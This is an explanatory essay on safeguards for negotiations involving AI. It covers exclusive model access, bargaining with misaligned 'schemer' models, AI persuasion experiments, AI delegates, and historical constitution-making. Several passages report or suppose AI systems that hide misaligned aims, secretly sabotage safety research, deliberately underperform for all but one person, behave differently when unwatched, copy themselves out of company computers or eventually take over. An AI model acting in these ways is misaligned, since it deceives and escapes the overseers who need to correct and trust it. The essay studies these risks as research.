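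The argument is a forecast based on AI capabilities well beyond those of 2025, and nobody has tested the remedy. But according to Forethought, companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress accelerates, a few months' lead could become an enormous gap in capabilities. Davidson and colleagues also expect companies to withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public for safety reasons.

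By their account, companies in April 2025 had no duty to publicly disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know that such a gap existed. A company may well be right to hold back a dangerous model, but doing so also gives the company sole access to that model.

Exclusive access to a model would matter in talks on an AI treaty. A company lobbying for a clause could use its internal model to find loopholes that government reviewers, using the public version, would miss. If the company lent the model to one delegation, that delegation could also predict the other side's concessions more accurately. Researchers who negotiate with an AI system itself would have a similar advantage if nobody else could question the same model.

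Sharing access also carries risks, because each new user could misuse the model or let someone steal it. To limit these risks, a company could keep the model on its own secure computers, let cleared staff from a safety institute, a legislature and both delegations use it there, and log every question, so that institutions would not need their own copies. The company could still cut off this access or offer a weaker version.

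A more serious problem is that a model could be secretly loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a model could help that person fully while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else. Several institutions could then have access to the model and gain little from it. Company staff and outsiders could check for this by giving the model the same draft clause, without revealing who was asking, and comparing the loopholes it found for each group.

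## When the other party is an AI system

A few researchers propose bargaining with AI systems as counterparts. They are mainly concerned with *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. They use the term *schemer* for a model that hides such aims while working towards them.

### Why people propose deals with AI systems

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagine a company that, in March 2028, relies on a misaligned model for programming. The model is too weak to seize power and gains nothing from honesty, so it secretly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

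A deal would give the first model a reason to own up. The company would donate money to a foundation that serves the model's interests. In return, the model would demonstrate its misalignment, stop the sabotage and point out security flaws. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the model had kept to the deal. Redwood Research focuses on models with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because a more powerful one might demand far more or ignore the offer.

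Making offers to AI models can work even if the models have no feelings, as long as the offers change what they do. The publication Transformer describes a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of lying about them, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it did. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

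*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes permanently giving advanced AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The law now treats an AI system as its company's property, and a company would replace a model that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. A capable misaligned model therefore has reason to resist, and each side does best by striking first.

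A simple game shows the value of contracts. A buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if both keep their word. If only one of them cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they never trade. If a court compensates the victim so that each gets 2 when one side cheats, both do better by keeping their word.

Contract law can't secure the civilisation-scale agreement that people might want most, a pact in which people and AI systems promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on billions of small trades that would together be worth more than a fight. But millions of contracts that each gave an AI system a little computing power could shift as much power as a treaty, without any legislature voting on the total.

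### Who could represent the AI

The company that runs a model is badly placed to represent it, because the company is the other party to most of the proposed deals. It saves money if the model accepts less, and it can retrain the model to do so. It also has a reason to make false offers, since a model that believes one may reveal its misalignment without getting anything in return, as Alexa Pan of Redwood told Transformer. The company keeps what it learns from the negotiation, which the model forgets by default.

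If a government negotiated with the model, the company's conflict of interest could affect what the model asked for. For example, the model might ask for more computing power, which could also increase the company's revenue. The government couldn't easily tell whether the request came from the model's own aims or from the company's training, so it might in effect be bargaining with the company.

Redwood's foundation would have a board of trustees to represent the model's interests, as long as doing so wasn't illegal or dangerous to humanity. The model would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. But the law has no ready way to bind trustees to an AI system, so a lot would depend on choosing people who took the job seriously.

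*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies on ordinary contracts between the company and several people the model trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. The company pays these people if the model is safe and useful for a fixed term, and they have promised the model to spend the money as it asks. A court can make the company pay because the contract is with a human, but only honour binds these people to keep their promise to the model.

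The model would suggest whom to trust as intermediaries. Nardo's sixteen examples include AI researchers, philosophers and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Because the model would be choosing its own intermediaries, a manipulative one could choose the people it found easiest to influence. The intermediaries would also control money that depended on the deal, so they should have no role in negotiating for the public. One commenter suggested putting the money in escrow and letting the intermediaries judge only whether the model had met the conditions.

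The model also needs a way to verify that the contract is real. Mikhail Samin pointed out in a comment that a company could fake all of the model's inputs. Nardo replied that this would be harder if the model could use the internet freely, since a video call with a well-known person is harder to fake than an email. But unrestricted access would also make the model harder to monitor.

Redwood Research suggests training a model on documents about an agreement so that it keeps the deal in later conversations. The company training the model would then control the model's memory of what they had agreed, so the trustees should approve those documents and keep their own copies.

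### Who may bargain for people

Researchers could start bargaining with a model without anyone's permission. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, feared that a culture that accepted such bargaining would lead individuals to "negotiate unilaterally". He also argued that people would end up rewarding the models that were best at convincing them they were owed something. Another commenter, Knight Lee, replied that many of these researchers would bargain anyway, and that bargaining by a few of them probably wouldn't determine whether AI took over. But Lee conceded that the current taboo may restrain some people.

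A written mandate would help. A company can let its staff offer a donation from its own funds, as in the $4,000 test, but it has no authority to offer legal rights, an exemption from safety rules or a share of humanity's future resources. Those promises would need approval from a legislature, or from several if they affected other countries.

Under treaty law, an agreement made by someone without authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state confirms it. Applying the same rule to deals with AI systems would protect the public, but a model that learned one researcher's promise was void might also distrust the next researcher. Companies should therefore publish the limits of their staff's authority before any talks and tell the model about them when talks begin.

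### Telling a fair offer from a trap

Even authorised negotiators might not understand what they are signing. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI systems could make agreements with each other and leave people out. The systems might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build another AI that they all trust. People offered a part in such a project probably couldn't distinguish between "proposals that will cheat us and those that will not".

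The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that people could enforce their rights. If a city's laws put mice in charge and gave them most of the property, the human residents would still soon hold the real power.

Careful review may not be enough when the other party can produce unlimited drafts. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve each dishonest proposal with an independent probability of 1%. If an AI system submitted 500 of them, the chance that at least one got through would be 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). It might need fewer submissions if it could predict the reviewers' reactions. People should therefore write the draft themselves and limit how many changes the AI can propose.

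Redwood mainly proposes bargaining early, before models become that capable, and paying for things people can check. Engineers can confirm a security flaw by exploiting it, and doctors can test a proposed drug in a trial. A promise to stop secret sabotage is much harder to check, so Redwood would delay most of the payment. But people would probably rely on more advanced AI systems to judge whether the first model had kept its promise, and they would need a reason to trust those systems too.

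These replies are reasonable for limited deals with weak models. They don't show that people could safely negotiate a lasting settlement with a system far more capable than themselves, and the proposal doesn't claim that they could.

### How well AI systems persuade people

An AI counterpart might also persuade negotiators to accept bad terms. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

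One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by nearly 12 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, about 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

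Giving models personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. This bears on Prasad's fear of a counterpart that studies each official's weaknesses. An earlier experiment had seemed to support that fear. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant.

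The study also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (the p-value was 0.07, not 0.04). The evidence that personal details help is therefore weak. But neither experiment tested a counterpart that knew much more than six facts, such as one that had studied years of a minister's speeches and messages.

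*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had each prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

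Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

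### From survey participants to negotiators

The people being persuaded were paid survey participants with little at stake. A treaty delegate has instructions, knows the subject and can consult colleagues before answering. Knowledge helped only a little in the 2026 experiments, where the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points with less informed participants and 5.4 with better informed ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the human persuaders they tested, and that the results may not extend to speech or face-to-face meetings.

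Other differences could make negotiators more vulnerable. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, while treaty talks can last years, and the experiments did not test whether the effect grows with repeated conversations. Delegates also have to decide technical questions on which they may have no firm opinion. We can therefore infer little about a treaty delegation from the size of these effects, but it would be unwise to assume that training protects negotiators from an AI that communicates in writing.

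The experiments suggest two simple precautions. Negotiators could limit the length and speed of an AI counterpart's messages, though this would also slow the flow of useful information. They could also wait before signing. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The thirty-day interval suggested earlier for human talks might therefore remove over half of the effect, provided the AI had no contact with the delegates during that time.

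### When AI models bargain for people

AI systems can also act as delegates for people, and the quality of the model then affects the terms of the deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the models then bargained without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

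The researchers also ran three other versions, making four in all. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12% to 13% of the price. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

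People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices.

This was a small test in which employees of the company that makes the models traded household goods. But the reason people didn't notice their losses probably applies to treaties too. A seller sees the agreed price but not what a better negotiator would have obtained, just as the legislature couldn't see its missing 40 units.

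The loss may be smaller in other markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated purchases between AI agents and found that buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, warns that when a firm automates its bargaining, a systematic error can recur across many deals. It compares the models' results with what game theory predicts for rational bargainers to show whether a model gave value away, wasted it through delay or accepted a deal worse than no deal.

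Governments could test an AI delegate in the same way before relying on it, using practice negotiations with a known best result. Total gains alone would be a poor test because similar totals could hide differences like those in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), where people made concessions because they cared about fairness, while language models accepted most offers.

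Using an AI delegate may also lead others to offer less. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled human offered an average of 3.17 points to others labelled human, but 2.49 to players presented as a person's AI delegate. A small country that could afford only AI delegates might therefore get worse opening offers.

### Faster talks and dependence on the supplier

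AI delegates can improve results partly because people no longer interfere. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own did, but people often changed or ignored its advice. People gained most when the AI acted for them, because they could no longer filter its proposals. The AI was no more capable in that role than in the others.

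In a treaty, people's ability to reject an AI's proposals is also a safeguard. They lose some value when they reject good proposals, but they may also stop a bad deal from a model that someone has manipulated. A sensible compromise would let AI delegates explore thousands of packages and require people to approve any offer before it became binding.

An AI mediator could save even more time by consulting every party at once. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground from participants' written opinions. People in British discussion groups preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They were members of the public discussing political questions, though, and did not have to make binding concessions.

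Parties to a deal still have a reason to mislead a mediator, however fast it works. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it, no voluntary procedure can generally complete every beneficial deal without an outside subsidy. Suppose one government would lose between 0 and 100 units by making a concession and another would gain between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The best possible procedure completes the deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25, which forgoes about 16% of the possible net gains.

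An AI mediator that only asked questions would face the same limit. It could do better if both governments let it check their confidential files. Its operator could then delete what it had read, which is impossible with a human mediator. But whoever controlled the model could learn how far each side was willing to concede and then mislead both, like the dishonest intermediary in the earlier example.

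Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions people can use the models to argue for, even if everyone has equal access. The supplier of an AI mediator could similarly bias it slightly towards one government, and the bias might be hard to see in any single settlement. The parties could test for this by giving the model the same dispute many times, with and without the countries' names swapped. They should also use the same version of the model for the whole negotiation and run it on computers that both sides can inspect.

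If both sides used AI delegates from the same company, a single fault or hidden instruction could affect both. Using different suppliers would reduce this risk but might give one side a weaker model. If the parties could download a model and run it themselves, the supplier would find it harder to change the model or cut off access, though the model could still be biased by its training.

### What changes in each safeguard

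Multi-party representation gives less protection when one counterpart can meet everyone at once. In five minutes, 193 copies of a model could talk privately to 193 delegations and share what they learned with each other. Delegates could agree to meet the AI only as a group, or compare transcripts each evening to check whether it had told them different things.

A ban on exclusive access would have to cover private chats as well as meetings. The operator's staff can talk to the model at any time, so having a second person in the meeting room is not enough. An outside institution needs access to the same version of the model, or the operator could change it between the talks and the institution's check.

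A lasting memory would give an AI system an advantage over negotiators who rotate, but its operator can erase that memory. The parties should therefore agree on what the system will carry over from one round to the next. A new version may also replace the system halfway through the talks, so the principals need to know whether the new version will keep the old one's promises.

Under the rule that separates negotiators from beneficiaries, nobody who works for the model's operator or owns shares in the operator should negotiate for the public. The operator will still have to provide technical help, but its engineers should not decide what to offer.

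Disclosure by the AI itself is less useful, because nobody can reliably check a model's statement about its own aims. The operator can instead disclose how it trained the model on the subjects under discussion and what hidden instructions it gave. Delegates should also declare which AI products they use. A delegate who drafts confidential notes with the operator's chatbot may be revealing their government's negotiating limits to that company.

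Adversarial reviewers would need tools unrelated to the AI counterpart, since a similar model might miss the same flaws. They should also test the counterpart, for example by checking whether it makes the same offer when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

The company also controls the transcripts. Redwood Research wants the company to keep important conversations and the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) so that later investigators can judge whether the model cheated. Because the company is an interested party, an outside custodian should hold copies of the conversations and weights.

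Companies train new models on public text, so future models could learn from published transcripts which arguments worked on the negotiators. A public record could also show them that people had kept their promises. The parties could therefore publish the terms and proof of payment while keeping the bargaining sealed.

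## How the safeguards work together, and who still holds power

Negotiators usually work under several safeguards at once, and even sensible ones can together produce a bad agreement or none at all. Two constitutions show how much the results can differ. In 1787, American delegates with a lot to gain wrote a constitution behind closed doors, and it took effect within two years. An elected council in Iceland drafted one largely in public in 2011, but parliament never adopted it.

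### Philadelphia, 1787 to 1790

Congress had asked the Philadelphia convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the thirteen states. Fifty-five delegates, from every state except Rhode Island, attended between 25 May and 17 September 1787. They kept the windows shut through the summer, forbade one another to repeat what they heard, and decided not to record how individuals voted. Rufus King of Massachusetts argued that delegates would often change their minds, so a list of their votes would fill the minutes with contradictions. James Madison said in old age that the convention could never have agreed on a constitution if it had met in public.

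Many delegates had a personal stake in the terms. About 25 of them owned slaves, and the finished text gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress and protected the slave trade until 1808. In 1913 the historian Charles Beard argued that delegates who held government debt also wanted a federal government strong enough to repay it. Later historians found that these holdings did not predict well how people voted. Elbridge Gerry, for example, was one of the largest holders at the convention but refused to sign.

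Thirty-nine delegates signed the Constitution. Gerry, George Mason and Edmund Randolph stayed to the end but refused to sign. Mason's written objections soon reached the newspapers, so the public heard from a critic who had attended the convention.

Ratification was much more open than the drafting. Under the Articles, any change needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates instead called for approval by specially elected conventions in nine states, which kept the decision away from legislatures that stood to lose power. Massachusetts approved by only 187 votes to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia (89 to 79) and New York (30 to 27) followed within weeks. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790. Amendments recommended by several conventions led to the Bill of Rights in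 1791. But enslaved people, nearly a fifth of the population, had no say in a text that protected their owners.

### Iceland, 2010 to 2013

Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, and protesters forced the government out a few months later. Parliament had been promising a full revision of the constitution since 1944, as Gylfason (2014) recounts in *Constitution on Ice*, so the new government gave the job to citizens instead. In November 2010 a forum of 950 people, chosen mostly at random, asked for changes including national ownership of natural resources and equal voting weight for urban and rural voters.

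Later that month, voters elected 25 people from 522 candidates to draft the text, on a turnout of 37%. Sitting members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election in January 2011 over problems such as the design of the ballots and voting booths. Parliament appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council anyway, replacing one who declined.

The council had about four months. It streamed meetings of the full council, posted transcripts and published successive drafts for comment, though its three subcommittees usually drafted in private. Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, counted 311 substantive proposals on the council's website from 204 Icelanders, about three quarters of them men. Hudson compared the drafts and attributed 29 changes, including a right of access to the internet, to these proposals. The evidence is persuasive but not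 conclusive, since the council may sometimes have had the same idea independently. According to Landemore's *When public participation matters*, the resulting draft was slightly better on some crucial points than drafts by experts alone.

All 25 members approved the text in July 2011. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, 73,509 people voted to make it the basis of a new constitution and 36,302 voted against, according to the Ministry of the Interior's *Advertisement of the results of the referendum on 20 October 2012* (2012). The yes vote was 67% of those who answered the question and 64% of all valid ballots. Statistics Iceland (2013) put turnout at 48.9%, so about 31% of registered voters voted yes.

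The old constitution still required two successive parliaments, with an election in between, to approve the new text. By spring 2013, 32 of the 63 members had publicly backed it. On the last night of the session, a supporter attached the text to another motion as an amendment, but the Speaker did not put it to a vote. The parties that had opposed the text won the April election. In September 2026, a Justice Ministry working group was still proposing to change the allocation of seats through ordinary election law, according to Iceland Review's *Election Reform Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats* (2026).

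### Why only one of them became law

Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the council, blames parliament's self-interest. Rural areas would have lost seats under equal voting weight, and public ownership of fish stocks threatened the owners of fishing vessels, whom he considers too powerful for politicians to challenge. When parliament decided whether to hold the referendum, 14 of the 22 members from Reykjavík voted yes. Support was lower among members from elsewhere, as Gylfason would expect, but 21 of the 41 still voted yes.

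In *Why the making of a crowd-sourced Constitution in Iceland failed*, the law professor Björg Thorarensen attributes the failure more to the design of the process. She argues that keeping the parties out of the drafting was bound to fail because they had to take a position eventually. The annulled election had also weakened the council's legitimacy. The governing parties then let a year pass without taking a position on the text, which left too little time to correct its flaws. In her account, an advisory referendum could not oblige members of parliament to pass a draft that still needed work.

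Iceland kept members of parliament out of drafting its new constitution because they had an interest in the result, but left them free to reject the draft out of that same interest. Jon Elster, whom Gylfason quotes, argues that an ordinary legislature should neither write a constitution nor ratify one. The drafters of the US Constitution in Philadelphia bypassed the state legislatures, but only by breaking the rules they worked under. A government that wanted to escape scrutiny could use the same excuse.

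The Speaker's decision probably mattered less than it seems, because the next parliament would also have had to approve the text. Gylfason thinks it would not have dared refuse. But the economy was recovering by then, and Hudson suggests that the urgency had gone. The American states, by contrast, had a central government that could not raise taxes and a convention chaired by George Washington. The two cases differ in too many ways to show what any one safeguard contributed.

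### Where safeguards help and hinder one another

Several safeguards depend on a good record, which new negotiators use to catch up and reviewers use as evidence. An ethics office can use declarations of interest to enforce a ban on negotiators with a stake in the result. Review has more effect if the ratifying body can send a text back. The Massachusetts convention could only recommend amendments, but its narrow vote made the recommendations hard to ignore.

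Openness can make negotiators less candid. According to Slate (2014), Elster's ideal process is shaped like an hourglass, with wide consultation before and after the drafting and a small, closed group in the middle. The study of 138 constitutions described earlier is evidence for participation during the drafting as well. Iceland's council debated calmly in public, but its members already agreed on a lot. Of the 23 who answered a newspaper's questions before the election, 22 favoured equal voting weight and 22 favoured national ownership of resources. Delegates from slave states and free states would have found it harder to make concessions on camera.

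Separating drafting from approval can lose an agreement supporters, because people who had no part in writing a text will know less about it and care less about saving it. One compromise would let a few legislators attend the talks without a vote and report to the rest. They could warn the drafters early about terms the legislature would reject. They could also use such warnings as threats to protect their own seats, so their advice should go on the record.

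Representation takes time. If every government needs five days to consult at home on each new draft, six drafts would take thirty days, even with all the governments consulting at once. Consulting on only three would save fifteen days, but each of those drafts would contain more changes, and people at home would have fewer chances to object.

### Who gains when negotiators lose power

When rules limit what negotiators can do, chairs and staff often gain influence. For example, if a rule bans private contact between delegates, the chair may be the only person who can still meet each delegation alone.

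According to Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, chairs have two advantages over everyone else. They learn in confidence what each party would accept, and they control the agenda and procedure. States give them these powers because parties that hide their real limits may never find a deal that suits them all. But a chair who knows those limits can propose whichever acceptable deal best suits the chair's own country.

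Tallberg's cases include Germany's EU presidency in 1999, when ministers were close to adopting a directive that would make carmakers pay for recycling old vehicles. Germany, which had a large car industry, took the directive off the agenda and then gathered enough allies to delay it. Tallberg also studied France's presidency in 2000, during talks on a new EU treaty. France kept as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

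These cases are good evidence that the presidency has power, although a former head of the Council's legal service had described it as "a responsibility without power". They can't be used to estimate how often chairs abuse their position, because Tallberg chose disputes in which the chair held an extreme view, so that any influence would be easier to trace. France might also have kept its votes without the chair, since the two countries had always had the same number.

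Trust can give a chair more power than the rules do. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) found that climate negotiators let a chair mediate when they believe the chair is competent and acting in everyone's interest. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final text, but the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the text adopted. Most countries welcomed her decision, but a captured chair could overrule a country's sound objection in the same way.

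Some chairs can also write the text themselves. The United Nations document *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee* lists presenting a whole draft in the chair's own name as one of a chair's options, usually as a last resort. Delegates then have to argue against an existing draft.

Secretariat staff and legal advisers often make the last changes to a draft, when everyone else is tired of it. In Iceland, a parliamentary committee asked a team of lawyers to tidy the council's text without changing its substance. By Gylfason's account, the lawyers rewrote the clause on natural resources in favour of the vessel owners. The committee restored the original clause but later changed one word, so that users of public resources would pay "normal" instead of "full" consideration. The council had already rejected "fair" because a court might read it as a right to a discount.

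Translators can change an agreement just as much. In February 1840 the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the Treaty of Waitangi, between Britain and Māori chiefs, into Māori overnight. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty. In the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave up *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept full authority over their lands and villages. New Zealanders still argue about what the chiefs agreed to. Williams wanted British rule, but historians disagree about whether he meant to mislead anyone. A second translator could have translated the Māori text back into English before the signing and exposed the difference.

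Whoever appoints the reviewers may have the most power. In the earlier example, an outsider had about a 5.8% chance of capturing a majority of five people, each with an independent 20% risk of capture. If those five are reviewers appointed by one official, who has the same 20% risk and would choose only compliant reviewers if captured, the outsider's chance rises to about 25% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.058). That is worse than the 20% risk of relying on a single reviewer whom nobody appointed. Choosing the five by an honest lottery instead brings the outsider's chance back towards 5.8%.

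### A 60-day negotiation over limits on AI training

In this hypothetical example, with assumed dates and numbers, governments have 60 days to agree on a limit for AI training. Twenty countries form five blocs, and each bloc sends one delegate to help draft the treaty. Four of the five delegates must approve the text.

| Assumed time | Safeguard | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Write the mandates, collect declarations and exclude anyone with shares in AI or chip companies | Legislatures and their ethics offices |
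| Before day 1 | Draw two teams of reviewers by lot | A court |
| Days 1–60 | Send two people to every outside meeting, and log it within a day | Delegations |
| Days 1–60 | Record the talks and publish a hash each evening | An archive independent of the secretariat |
| Days 26–35 | Search the first full draft for loopholes | The two review teams, working separately |
| Days 36–45 | Replace lead negotiators with their deputies | Governments in each bloc |
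| Days 46–55 | Consult all twenty countries on the revised draft | Bloc coordinators |
| Days 56–60 | Compare the final text with the reviewed one, then vote by secret ballot | Reviewers, then delegates |
| Days 61–90 | Inspect the record and vote on ratification | Legislatures |

Suppose an AI company wants the agreement to include the loophole described earlier, under which further training of a finished model counts as a new run. It bribes a delegate with the secret promise of a job. The delegate does not declare the offer, meets the company at an unlogged dinner and proposes the wording on day 12. The wording looks harmless, so the other delegates accept it. Disclosure and the two-person rule have both failed to prevent this.

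The loophole must next get past two review teams. If each team has a 70% chance of spotting it and their chances are independent, at least one will find it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). If both rely on the same AI model and miss the same things, the figure falls towards 70%. The transcript then shows who proposed the wording, and the deputy who takes over on day 36 has no reason to defend it.

The company could instead try to block the treaty, which needs two delegates. If each delegate had an independent 20% risk of capture, the company would have about a 26% chance of capturing at least two, but only a 0.7% chance of capturing the four it would need to force through a bad text by votes alone.

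**A private side deal.** On day 50 the leaders of the two most powerful countries agree by telephone that the limit won't apply to military models. They tell none of the delegates. The reviewers find nothing wrong with the text because the exemption isn't in it. The archive has no recording of the call.

Existing law gives limited protection against secret side agreements. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, states can't rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body, but two governments that both want to keep a secret promise don't need a court to enforce it. The treaty could require every government to declare in writing that it has made no side agreements. If a declaration were false, the other governments could more easily argue that fraud had led them to consent. They would still have to discover the deal, perhaps by noticing that both countries refused to let inspectors into the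 same kind of site.

Legislatures may learn of side arrangements only by chance. In July 2015, two members of the US Congress learned on a visit to Vienna that Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had confidential arrangements for inspecting a military site. The US administration replied that the agency routinely keeps such documents confidential. Legislators voting on the main agreement needed to know that the documents existed, even if that practice may be a good reason to keep them from the public.

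**A captured secretariat.** The reviewers have closed the loophole by making the limit cover "all computation used to train a model". On day 58, while preparing the final copies, a member of the secretariat changes the phrase to "computation used in a training run". Rotation has made this attack easier, because the deputies have led the talks for only three weeks and rely on the secretariat to tell them what has changed.

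If three people checked the final text by eye, each with an independent 30% chance of noticing the change, all three would miss it about a third of the time (0.7³). A computer comparison with the reviewed draft would find it at once, provided the copy of that draft came from the independent archive. If the secretariat also ran the archive, it could supply a false copy.

American delegates may have faced something similar in 1787. In 1798 Albert Gallatin, a congressman, claimed that Gouverneur Morris, who polished the constitution's wording, had tried to give Congress a general power to spend by changing a comma to a semicolon. Gallatin said another delegate noticed and restored the comma.

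A secretariat could influence the outcome without changing the final text, by scheduling an awkward topic for midnight or describing one bloc's proposal in its summaries as the emerging compromise. Comparing drafts would reveal neither tactic. Delegates could reduce this risk by writing their own summaries and having the blocs take turns choosing the order of topics.

### Emergency exceptions

Suppose that on day 20 an AI model copies itself out of a company's computers, and governments want to halt all large training runs within 48 hours. They can't spend ten days on review and another ten on consultation. If the agreement had no emergency exception, they would probably ignore its rules altogether.

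Whoever can declare an emergency could use that power to switch off the safeguards. The blocs could therefore agree before the talks that an exception needs the support of four of the five delegates and suspends only the slow steps. Recording a call and having a second person listen add almost no delay, so those rules should stay in force. Emergency terms should also cover only measures that governments can reverse, such as a halt, and exclude permanent rights or payments.

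A *sunset clause* makes a measure expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. How well it works depends on who can renew it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Two surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act needed a vote of Congress to be renewed. Congress renewed them several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to agree on another extension.

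The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal of emergency powers should require a larger majority, rising from a simple majority to 80%. This would make it hard for a government to keep those powers permanently.

It also makes a useful measure easier to end. For example, a halt on AI training might need four of five votes at each renewal, and a company might have the same 26% chance of capturing enough delegates to block it. If the delegates change each time and the risks are independent, the company has about a 60% chance of ending the halt at one of the first three renewals (1 − 0.74³). The company could also stockpile chips and start training the day after the halt expired.

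In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions and might leave the country without a government.

A treaty could avoid part of the problem by setting different rules for when powers and limits end. A new power, such as the right to search a company's offices, would expire after 90 days unless the legislatures renewed it. The halt would continue until a set review date, when a simple majority of the blocs could end it. Before that vote, reviewers who had no part in declaring the emergency would publish the evidence for it and the record of how the delegates decided.
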